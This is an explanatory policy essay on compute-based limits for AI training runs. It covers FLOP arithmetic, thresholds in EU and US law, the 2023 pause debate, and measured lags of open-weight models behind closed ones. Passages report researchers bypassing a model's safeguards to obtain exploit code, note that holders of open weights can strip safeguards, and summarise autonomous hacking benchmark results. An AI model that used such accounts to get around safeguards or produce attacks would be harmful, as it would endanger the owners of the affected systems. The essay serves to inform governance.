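# Why limits on large AI training runs may not contain AI capability

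## Limits on training runs and the argument that they leave capability uncontained

Several of the main laws on advanced AI define which models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them. Proposals to slow or stop AI development usually use the same measure. It is practical because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and few organisations can pay for that or do it unnoticed. A training limit is any rule or pledge that caps, delays or forbids training runs above a stated size.

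Since 2023, critics have objected that limits on large training runs leave much AI capability untouched. Models already released stay in circulation, and people keep improving them. Many specialised models, such as those that generate images or speech, never needed a large run. The objection is sound for some capabilities and weak for others, and people disagree about it partly because they use "contain" to mean different things.

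### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A present-day AI model is a neural network, consisting of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token. The computer repeats this over trillions of tokens. What the model learns is stored in its weights, which are an ordinary computer file.

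Some developers publish their model's weights. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. A closed model stays on its developer's servers and customers use it through a service, so the developer can filter their requests or cut off their access.

Developers call the long first training run pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small amount of new data, such as medical questions or recordings in one language. It changes the same weights with a fraction of the computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put that fraction at usually about 1% of the pre-training computation, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model.

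Inference is the use of the finished model. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, notes that a service with hundreds of millions of users can use far more computation for inference in total than its developer used for training. Developers can also get better results from the same weights by using more computation on each question, letting the model reason at length or try many answers.

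### Why regulators chose computing power

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for regulating computing power, or "compute", because it is the one ingredient of AI that exists as physical equipment. A large training run is hard to hide because it occupies a data centre and uses a great deal of electricity. The owner of the chips can refuse to let others use them. An outsider, such as a cloud provider, can measure how much computation is used. A small number of firms dominate the key steps in the chip supply chain: chip design, fabrication, and production of the lithography machines that fabrication depends on. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties. They are easy to copy and share, and one person's use of them doesn't limit anyone else's.

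Compute is a useful target for regulation partly because researchers have found that it is closely related to what models can do. As developers increase training compute, along with the number of weights and the amount of data, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve. These regularities are called scaling laws. Heim and Koessler add some practical advantages for regulators. A developer can estimate the compute before a run begins, when a regulator still has time to act. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

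The link from prediction error to practical ability is looser. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at around 2×10^22 operations. The law-journal article reports this case and notes that some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Whether the jumps are real or come from the scoring may not matter much to a regulator, because an attack on a computer system either works or it doesn't, and a smooth error curve gives little warning of when attacks will start to work.

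### Estimating the size of a run

Limits on training runs are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A threshold in FLOP applies to the total for the whole run, not to the FLOP per second that chip makers quote, which measures speed.

For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

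Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That falls just under the European Union's line of 10^25. The same model would cross the line at about 24 trillion tokens.

According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, the run above would occupy about 3,300 of these chips for ten weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 10,000 of them for a year, and a run of 10^23 FLOP would need about fifty for ten weeks. Real runs fall well short of the rated speed, so the actual numbers are higher, though newer chips reduce them.

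There is disagreement about what the total should include. The EU adds up the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe pre-training and because downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times. In the worked example, including fine-tuning doesn't change the result, since even an extra 14% brings the total only to 7.2×10^24. Including data generation could change the result for a developer who uses another model to generate training data on a large scale.

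### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. These are the best-known thresholds as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Threshold | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk"; duties to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | In force; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
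| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Incident reports and, for the largest developers, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Safety framework and incident reports for the largest developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

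The European threshold is somewhat flexible. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as it stood in July 2026, 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it has the power and the duty to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It has not done so yet. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged a change because tens of models were about to pass the threshold, but that the Commission had made no commitment.

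Enforcement has begun, and the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

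American law has developed less steadily. President Biden's 2023 executive order was the first working example of a compute threshold, but President Trump revoked it on taking office. Before the two state laws in the table, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. That bill explicitly covered fine-tuning, and would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3×10^25 operations as a new model subject to its own requirements. The two state laws in the table consider company size as well as compute, and reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

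All of these rules concern training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches any duty to the compute used for inference.

### Trigger, cap and pause

All four instruments in the table use the threshold to trigger scrutiny, and none sets a maximum size for a training run. Above the threshold, the developer has to report to the authorities, run tests or produce documentation. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds in this role and warn against using them for more than this. They think compute should act as an initial filter, and that the results of tests on the model should decide which safeguards it needs. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the regulator can lift them once they prove unnecessary.

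A cap, by contrast, forbids runs above a certain size for as long as the rule lasts, whatever tests might show. No law in the table contains one, but Sastry and colleagues describe how governments might enforce a cap, for example by using chips that physically cannot be linked in large enough numbers, or by requiring several parties to approve a risky run. They offer these as illustrations and disagree widely among themselves about which would be desirable.

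A pause is a prohibition that is meant to end, so its value depends on what people do while it lasts and what happens when it lifts. One worry is an overhang, in which unused potential, such as cheaper and faster chips, builds up during the pause and allows a sudden jump in capability afterwards.

The objection that a training limit fails to contain capability is stronger against caps and pauses than against triggers. If a dangerous model takes so little compute that it falls below the threshold, a regulator relying on a trigger misses a case it would have liked to see, but other laws may still apply to the model. A cap or a pause has failed at its purpose, at least for that model. Much of the debate over "compute thresholds" sets criticism of caps against defences of triggers.

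### The pause debate of 2023

The objection took shape in reply to an open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories said they wanted only to step back from the race to ever larger models, not to pause AI development in general. They also asked for tracking of large pools of computing power and for watermarking systems to help trace leaked models, so they were already aware that copies of models could circulate.

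The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the containment objection most plainly in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They wrote that halting new development does nothing about the harms of models already in use. They also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons and human cloning because language models cost orders of magnitude less to build, the cost was falling fast, and the know-how was already widespread. Their best evidence was a four-gigabyte model, derived from Meta's language model LLaMA, that ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They placed its capabilities in the same class as GPT-3's and concluded that containing such models "is a non-starter".

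Another claim in the same piece has held up less well. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that larger models were no longer the main source of new capability, and that progress had shifted to connecting models with other software. Connecting models to tools did turn out to matter a great deal, but developers also kept scaling. A year later, Heim and Koessler found that training compute was still growing about fourfold each year.

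Other early critics reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Tim Hwang, chief executive of the data company FiscalNote, said in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) that it was hard to put the genie back in the bottle because the largest technology companies were spending tens of billions of dollars to beat one another. He doubted that anyone would obey a pause, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan's argument would hold even if everyone did.

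In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI among people who all regarded it as dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Pause For Thought*, they could not agree on what "pause" meant or whether one was possible, but they roughly agreed on what a successful one would look like. Governments would ban frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for example by forbidding any training run that used more compute than GPT-4's. Smaller models would remain legal, perhaps under a licensing agency.

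The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) disputed that picture on several grounds in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Existing models become more useful as hardware improves, because cheaper computation lets them generate many ideas, compare them and check their own work. Chips had doubled in performance per dollar about every two and a half years, a rate that would make AI systems sixteen times faster after a decade without training larger ones. Belrose also argued that developers would find projects that technically fell outside the definition of "frontier", and that the pause would become harder to enforce every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller. She assumed throughout that some countries would stay out of the agreement, having argued that a worldwide pause was very unlikely and would itself be dangerous.

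### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, the argument runs:

1. Models whose weights developers have released stay available, whatever happens to later training runs.
2. People who hold those weights can improve the models cheaply, by fine-tuning, by adding tools or by spending more on inference.
3. Many useful specialised models need little training compute and fall far below any threshold in law.
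4. So a limit on large training runs does not contain the capabilities that released models and small specialised models provide.

Sastry and colleagues, who defend compute regulation, accept most of premise 1: they state that restricting access to a trained model is much harder than restricting access to chips. The premise does not extend to closed models, because their developers can withdraw them. How many capabilities are available only in closed models depends on the open–closed lag, the time that open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

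Estimates cited by Heim and Koessler support premise 2, suggesting that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If the upper estimate is right, enhancements would raise the 6.3×10^24 FLOP model in the worked example to the level of a model trained with about 1.3×10^26 FLOP, from below the European threshold to above the American ones. Ansari makes a similar case for inference, using illustrative rather than measured figures, in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take 10^24 in another that reasons longer over each answer. The word "cheaply" in the premise also needs a limit, because the premise does not imply that such additions can bring a weak model to every level of capability.

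Sastry and colleagues openly concede premise 3. They list narrow, low-compute models with dangerous capabilities among the weaknesses of their own approach and expect that other measures will have to deal with them. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, an essay from the AI company Hugging Face, gives everyday examples of low-compute models. OpenAI's CLIP, which relates images to text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, remain among the most downloaded models on the company's site, and by the essay's estimate, training them today would cost a few thousand dollars at most. Both analyse material that already exists, so they show that cheap models can be widely useful but don't prove that convincing fakes are equally cheap to produce.

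The conclusion follows from the premises, but it covers only capabilities that are already available or that small models can reach. To claim that training limits contain nothing worth containing, a critic must also assume that the capabilities people most fear belong to one of those two groups. Kapoor and Narayanan did hold something like this view, since they thought the pressing harms came from existing models and regarded the long-term dangers as speculative. The signatories of the letter, however, feared systems that nobody had built yet. The four steps do not address that fear, because a model that does not exist has no weights to copy. How long such a model would stay out of reach is still disputed. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lowers the training compute that a given capability needs, so a threshold fixed in FLOP allows more capable models every year.

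### What "contain" can mean

People who ask whether a limit contains a capability may have any of four aims in mind, and a limit can achieve one but not another.

The most ambitious aim is to prevent anyone from developing a new capability. Only a cap or a pause on training runs can attempt this. It can work only while the capability requires a run above the limit, and a single developer outside the agreement can defeat it.

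Keeping a capability from malicious users depends more on controlling access to models than on limiting training. The developer of a very powerful closed model can still do this by screening customers and refusing dangerous requests, but publishing the weights even once permanently removes that protection. A training limit helps only by making the models that could be published less capable.

A regulator may settle for slowing the spread of a capability, so that ten organisations have it next year rather than a thousand. Cost slows the spread considerably even without a rule. Unlike the second aim, this one can still be met if there is partial leakage.

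Defenders of thresholds usually fall back on the aim of gaining time. The law-journal article predicts that capabilities will reach many more actors as algorithms improve, but argues that it still helps if responsible developers have them first, because those developers can study them and prepare defences before everyone else has them. By that standard, a limit can succeed even if all its effects are temporary, provided somebody uses the extra time.

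### Four test cases

Capabilities arise in such different ways that a general verdict on training limits would be of little use to anyone drafting those limits. Four capabilities cover most of the range.

The first is finding and exploiting flaws in software. This skill comes with general programming ability, so it is strongest in large general-purpose models. Defenders need it as much as attackers do, because system owners must find the same flaws to repair them. The 2023 US executive order listed powerful offensive cyber operations among its reasons for monitoring large models.

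By contrast, further progress at the frontier adds little to the harm done by faking a real person's image or voice. Specialised models are well suited to the task, the victim is usually a private individual or a company's payments clerk, and a fake does damage as soon as it is good enough to convince one person.

Models that design biological sequences, the strings of letters that describe DNA or proteins, are also specialised, but the worst outcome, a pathogen that could kill a great many people, is far more serious. Their specialisation and the severity of that outcome together explain why the 2023 order set its biological threshold a thousand times lower than its general one.

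The last case is the automation of AI research, in which AI systems propose new training methods, write the code and run the experiments. It relies on the strongest general models and a large supply of chips for experiments, so it is the most natural target for a limit on compute. It also affects the other three cases, because each improvement in training methods lowers the computing power that others need to build a model for breaking into software, imitating a voice or designing a protein.

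## Checking whether a capability is already in downloadable models

Anyone drafting a training limit needs to know whether a downloadable model already has the capability in question. If only closed models have it, the drafter needs an estimate of how long that will last.

A few model names recur in the measurements. GLM (from Z.ai), Kimi (from Moonshot) and DeepSeek are Chinese open-weight models. Claude (from the American company Anthropic) and the GPT models mentioned here (from OpenAI) are closed. Claude versions have names such as Opus, Fable and Mythos.

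### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer usually publishes a model by uploading its weights to a hosting site. The largest is Hugging Face, which holds more than 200,000 text-generation models according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Every download is a complete working copy that its holder can upload elsewhere under another name. The developer can delete the original page and the site can take down copies it recognises, but neither can remove the files on other people's disks. Releasing a corrected version doesn't change those files either, whereas every customer of a closed model gets a correction as soon as the developer installs it.

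The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, needed nothing from the developer, Z.ai, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran the tests on their own cloud servers. Because they never used Z.ai's service, Z.ai could not watch, refuse or stop the tests.

Some people want open weights for this reason. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), a plan for how physicists might use AI, lists it as an advantage that no data goes to any company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts it as a benefit that a provider can't change or discontinue an open-weight model. It also describes this as a persistent and irreversible risk when a model has dangerous capabilities.

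Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer built in, so the best time to act is before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removing harmful material from the training data as a useful way to keep a capability out of an open-weight model, though selection errors and the volume of data make this difficult.

### How the US government took two closed models offline

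In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a government can withdraw a closed model. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of security partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce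 Department had sent the directive.

The government let selected American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter during that time against the problem that prompted the order. No government could interrupt access to GLM-5.2 in this way, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep running it.

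Still, the order may not have removed the capability that worried the government. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result. If that result is right, the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people while a downloadable model could do what the government objected to. Customers also keep any outputs they saved before the withdrawal, and some may use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

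### What an open–closed lag measures

Measuring the lag takes a test and two dates. For a given score s on the test:

lag(s) = date the first open-weight model reached s − date the first closed model reached s

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between closed and open-weight models using a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, 64 days earlier.

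By 3 December the same model was still the best open-weight one available, and Raschka put it 93 days behind. The lag had grown by 29 days only because that much time had passed since Kimi's release. A lag is therefore smallest when measured on the day an open-weight model is released, and it grows by a day every day until the next release. Published figures mix release-day lags, lags measured later, and averages over several months.

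The lag also measures only how old a closed model's achievement was when an open-weight model matched it, so it leaves out achievements that have not been matched. On 3 December, no open-weight model had reached the 368 scored by the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, and the 93-day lag does not predict when one will. AISI gives the same warning about its own results, because two closed models in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

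### The measurements so far

AISI has published the most detailed measurement for a single field, hacking. It gave the models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight need a specialist with ten years of experience or more. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

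AISI then tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro fell short of a weaker Claude model that was seven months older. AISI regards this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks and they have no active defenders. Its overall estimate of the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

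AISI also calculated that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, so its comparison doesn't account for these price differences. For the price of one attempt with Opus, someone could make about 70 with V4-Pro, which may close part of the gap on tasks where repeated attempts help.

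CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 that month and combined the test results using item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations. The method estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so not every model has to be run on every test. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on overall ability and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on hacking. These are lags of about six months overall and four months on hacking. The agreement with AISI on Opus 4.6 is reassuring because the two institutes used separate sets of tasks.

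The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model on its composite index of many benchmarks and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule favors open-weight models, because Epoch refits its index many times on random resamples of the scores and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of them. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

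Epoch's published scores show why the rule matters. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model, had scored 153.5 five months earlier, on 18 November 2025. Both scores have margins of error several points wide, so the two-point gap may not reflect a real difference in capability.

Epoch has also measured narrower abilities. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a hacking version of the index to GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on a visual reasoning test in which models study photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

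Two further estimates are based on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research with 291 hacking tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR, most of it on software tasks. Mozilla also converts the lag into a difference in ability. It estimates that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can.

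| Measurement | Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Composite of many benchmarks | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Composite, overall and hacking | About 6 and about 4 months |
| The Decoder, 2026 | 291 hacking tasks, by task length | 5.7 months |
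| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR tasks, by task length | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Composite for hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo, the best American model) |

All of these fall between three and seven months. Raschka's figure for Amazon Ergo is relevant to the June episode because Ergo matched the general score of Claude Fable 5, the model the government had taken offline. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed that score on 4 November, so less than five months after Fable 5 appeared, people could download a model that scored higher on this index. The index measures general ability, so this does not prove that Kimi is as good at hacking as Fable 5.

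### Why the figures disagree

The method often affects these lag estimates more than the year does, so they don't reliably show a trend. *Beyond the Binary* quotes a 2024 estimate from Epoch of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In October 2025 Epoch put the average lag for January 2023 to October 2025 at three months. These periods overlap, so open-weight models catching up can't account for the whole difference. Raschka's lags at release don't fall steadily either: they were 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 175 for Amazon Ergo in December.

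Estimates of how far open-weight models lag disagree partly because the lag really does vary by skill. AISI found a longer lag on the simulated network than on the short tasks. It can't tell whether the models stall because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they fail to keep track of a long plan. Research with no fixed answer may be even harder for them. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* gives six months to a year as the usual rule of thumb for the lag, but adds that in practice open models are noticeably less useful for theoretical physics.

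The scoring rule can determine whether open-weight or closed models come out ahead. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a cyber defence test in which models write rules for detecting attacks. On one stage, the typical open-weight model led the typical closed one by 0.63 to 0.43 under the benchmark's own scoring, but trailed it by 0.63 to 0.70 under the new scoring. The best open-weight and best closed models were never more than 0.04 apart under the new scoring, so a lag calculated from this test would be close to zero.

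The result also depends on how many tokens the tester lets a model use. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of about three hours with two million tokens and more than ten hours with ten million. A tester who gives one side of the comparison more tokens can therefore create or remove a lag.

Developers can also train towards tests that they can see. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. CAISI's results fit that explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private CAISI test that asks models to rewrite a program in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The wider gap may be partly due to the difference in tasks, but anyone relying on the public test alone would have seen a gap of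 6 points instead of 36.

Old tests also fail when strong models score close to the maximum, which can hide differences between them. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, about the same as the closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) advises against using one set of benchmarks for all periods, because each benchmark suits the period in which it was made.

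All these measurements start from the date when a closed model became public or outside testers got access to it. Epoch and Raschka both point out that laboratories may have reached the same level earlier with models they kept to themselves. The public date is the right starting point for judging the risk of misuse by the public, but an estimate of how long a cap on training might have delayed a capability should start from when the first developer trained a model with it. That lag is longer than the published one by an unknown amount.

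### What it takes to run these models

"Anyone can download it" does not mean that anyone can run it. A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it, and a simple formula gives the minimum:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI ran a compressed version that stores each parameter in one byte, after checking that it reproduced Z.ai's published scores. The weights of this version take up about 700 gigabytes. A high-end consumer graphics card holds around 32 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H200, one of the data-centre chips CAISI used, holds 141. Five H200s can barely hold the weights, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing, so in practice running it takes a server with eight.

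That is far beyond a home computer, but a company, a university or an organised criminal group can easily afford to rent such a server. It is also tiny compared with the thousands of chips used in a large training run, so running the model lacks the features that make training visible to a regulator. People without a server can pay a hosting company per token. The hosting company can refuse them, as a closed developer can, but they may find another host.

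Smaller open-weight models run on ordinary machines. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. That finding is now dated, but Epoch's list of work on open-weight models, which ran to the end of October 2026, contained no newer estimate. Small models have kept improving, and in November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described running Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. At one byte per parameter it needs 27 gigabytes of memory, and stronger compression halves that. It is far smaller than the models in the table, so the lags listed there do not apply to it.

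### Deciding whether a capability is out

With these measurements, a drafter can place a named capability in one of three groups. It is *out* if a model downloadable today has it. It is *nearly out* if only closed models have it, but a developer has announced that it will publish the weights of a model with that capability, or someone is likely to do so before the rule could take effect, given the usual lag. Otherwise it is *not out*.

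1. Describe the capability as a task with a pass mark, including how much human help and money the user may spend. Nobody can put a date on "good at hacking".
2. Find a test of that task. The best ones are recent and private, an outside body runs them, and the leading models still score well below 100%.
3. Look up the best open-weight model on that test, and make sure that its weights are really available for download. Developers sometimes promise weights and deliver them later.
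4. If it fails, find the date when the first closed model passed and add the lag for the closest field, using the whole range. AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, and none of the figures above measures how well models generate images or speech or design biological sequences.
5. Note which hardware the model needs, because that determines who can use it.

Passing the test shows that a downloadable model has the capability, but failing is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may not have got the best performance out of the model. AISI says it made no special effort to do so and probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

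One example is the ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack without human help. ExploitBench is a suitable test. It uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores a model by the share of milestones it reaches on the way to full control. A drafter in early July 2026 might set the pass mark at 57%, the score Claude Mythos Preview got in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, so downloadable models do not yet have the capability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and AISI's figure for how long downloadable models take to catch up is 4 to 7 months, which suggests they will reach the pass mark between August and November. A rule first proposed in July would have little chance of taking effect by then, so the right answer is "nearly out".

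Events moved at about that speed. Kimi K3 followed within weeks, and CAISI measured it at 32% on the same test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. After those two weeks, no one could keep the model from circulating.

GLM-5.3's weights were public by the end of September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model was strong at building complete attacks on its own, five months after Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch later found something similar. It reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had been published but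 not yet delivered to users.

By the looser standard, a working attack without human help, the capability is therefore already out in downloadable models. It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 meets the stricter standard of matching Mythos Preview. Barry places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from his October article gives March or April, around when Mythos Preview was announced, but counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights gives a date before the announcement. A drafter who needs the stricter standard should write "nearly out" and check again after the next major open-weight release. GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, so its users need a server or a paid hosting service.

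## Estimating what can be added to an existing model without a large training run

A downloadable model that fails a test today may pass it after someone improves it. The four main ways to do this without repeating the original training run are to fine-tune the model on new examples, train it to reason by trial and error, train it on a stronger model's answers, or give it more computing power and better tools when it is used. A drafter who has marked a capability "not out" needs a rough idea of how much these methods could improve the best available base model (the model the improver starts from).

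### Fine-tuning on new examples

Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure on much less data, so the formula C = 6 × N × D still gives the compute required. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of new text (about 750 books) would take 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of a percent of the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the earlier worked example.

Memory is usually a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The training program has to store several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. In a common set-up the total comes to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for this model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of added ones. A model keeps its weights in large grids, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and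 A (r rows, k columns), and the model then uses

W′ = W + B × A

With d = k = 8,192 and r = 16, W contains 67 million numbers, while A and B together contain 262,144, or 0.4% as many. Training takes only about a third less arithmetic, because the program still runs every example through the full model, but it no longer needs most of the extra memory. The result is a small file that people can share separately from the base model.

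Some companies do further training on a far larger scale. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pre-training on mostly code and then used reinforcement learning, which the next part explains. On CursorBench, a private test drawn from the work of Cursor's own engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36% and Composer 2 scored 61%, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 64% for GPT-5.4.

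The gain was smaller on public tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems, Composer 2 scored 74%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65% in Cursor's set-up but 73% in its own developer's, so the improvement could be as small as about one percentage point. Part of the gain on CursorBench probably comes from training the model on the same kind of task and in the same software as the test.

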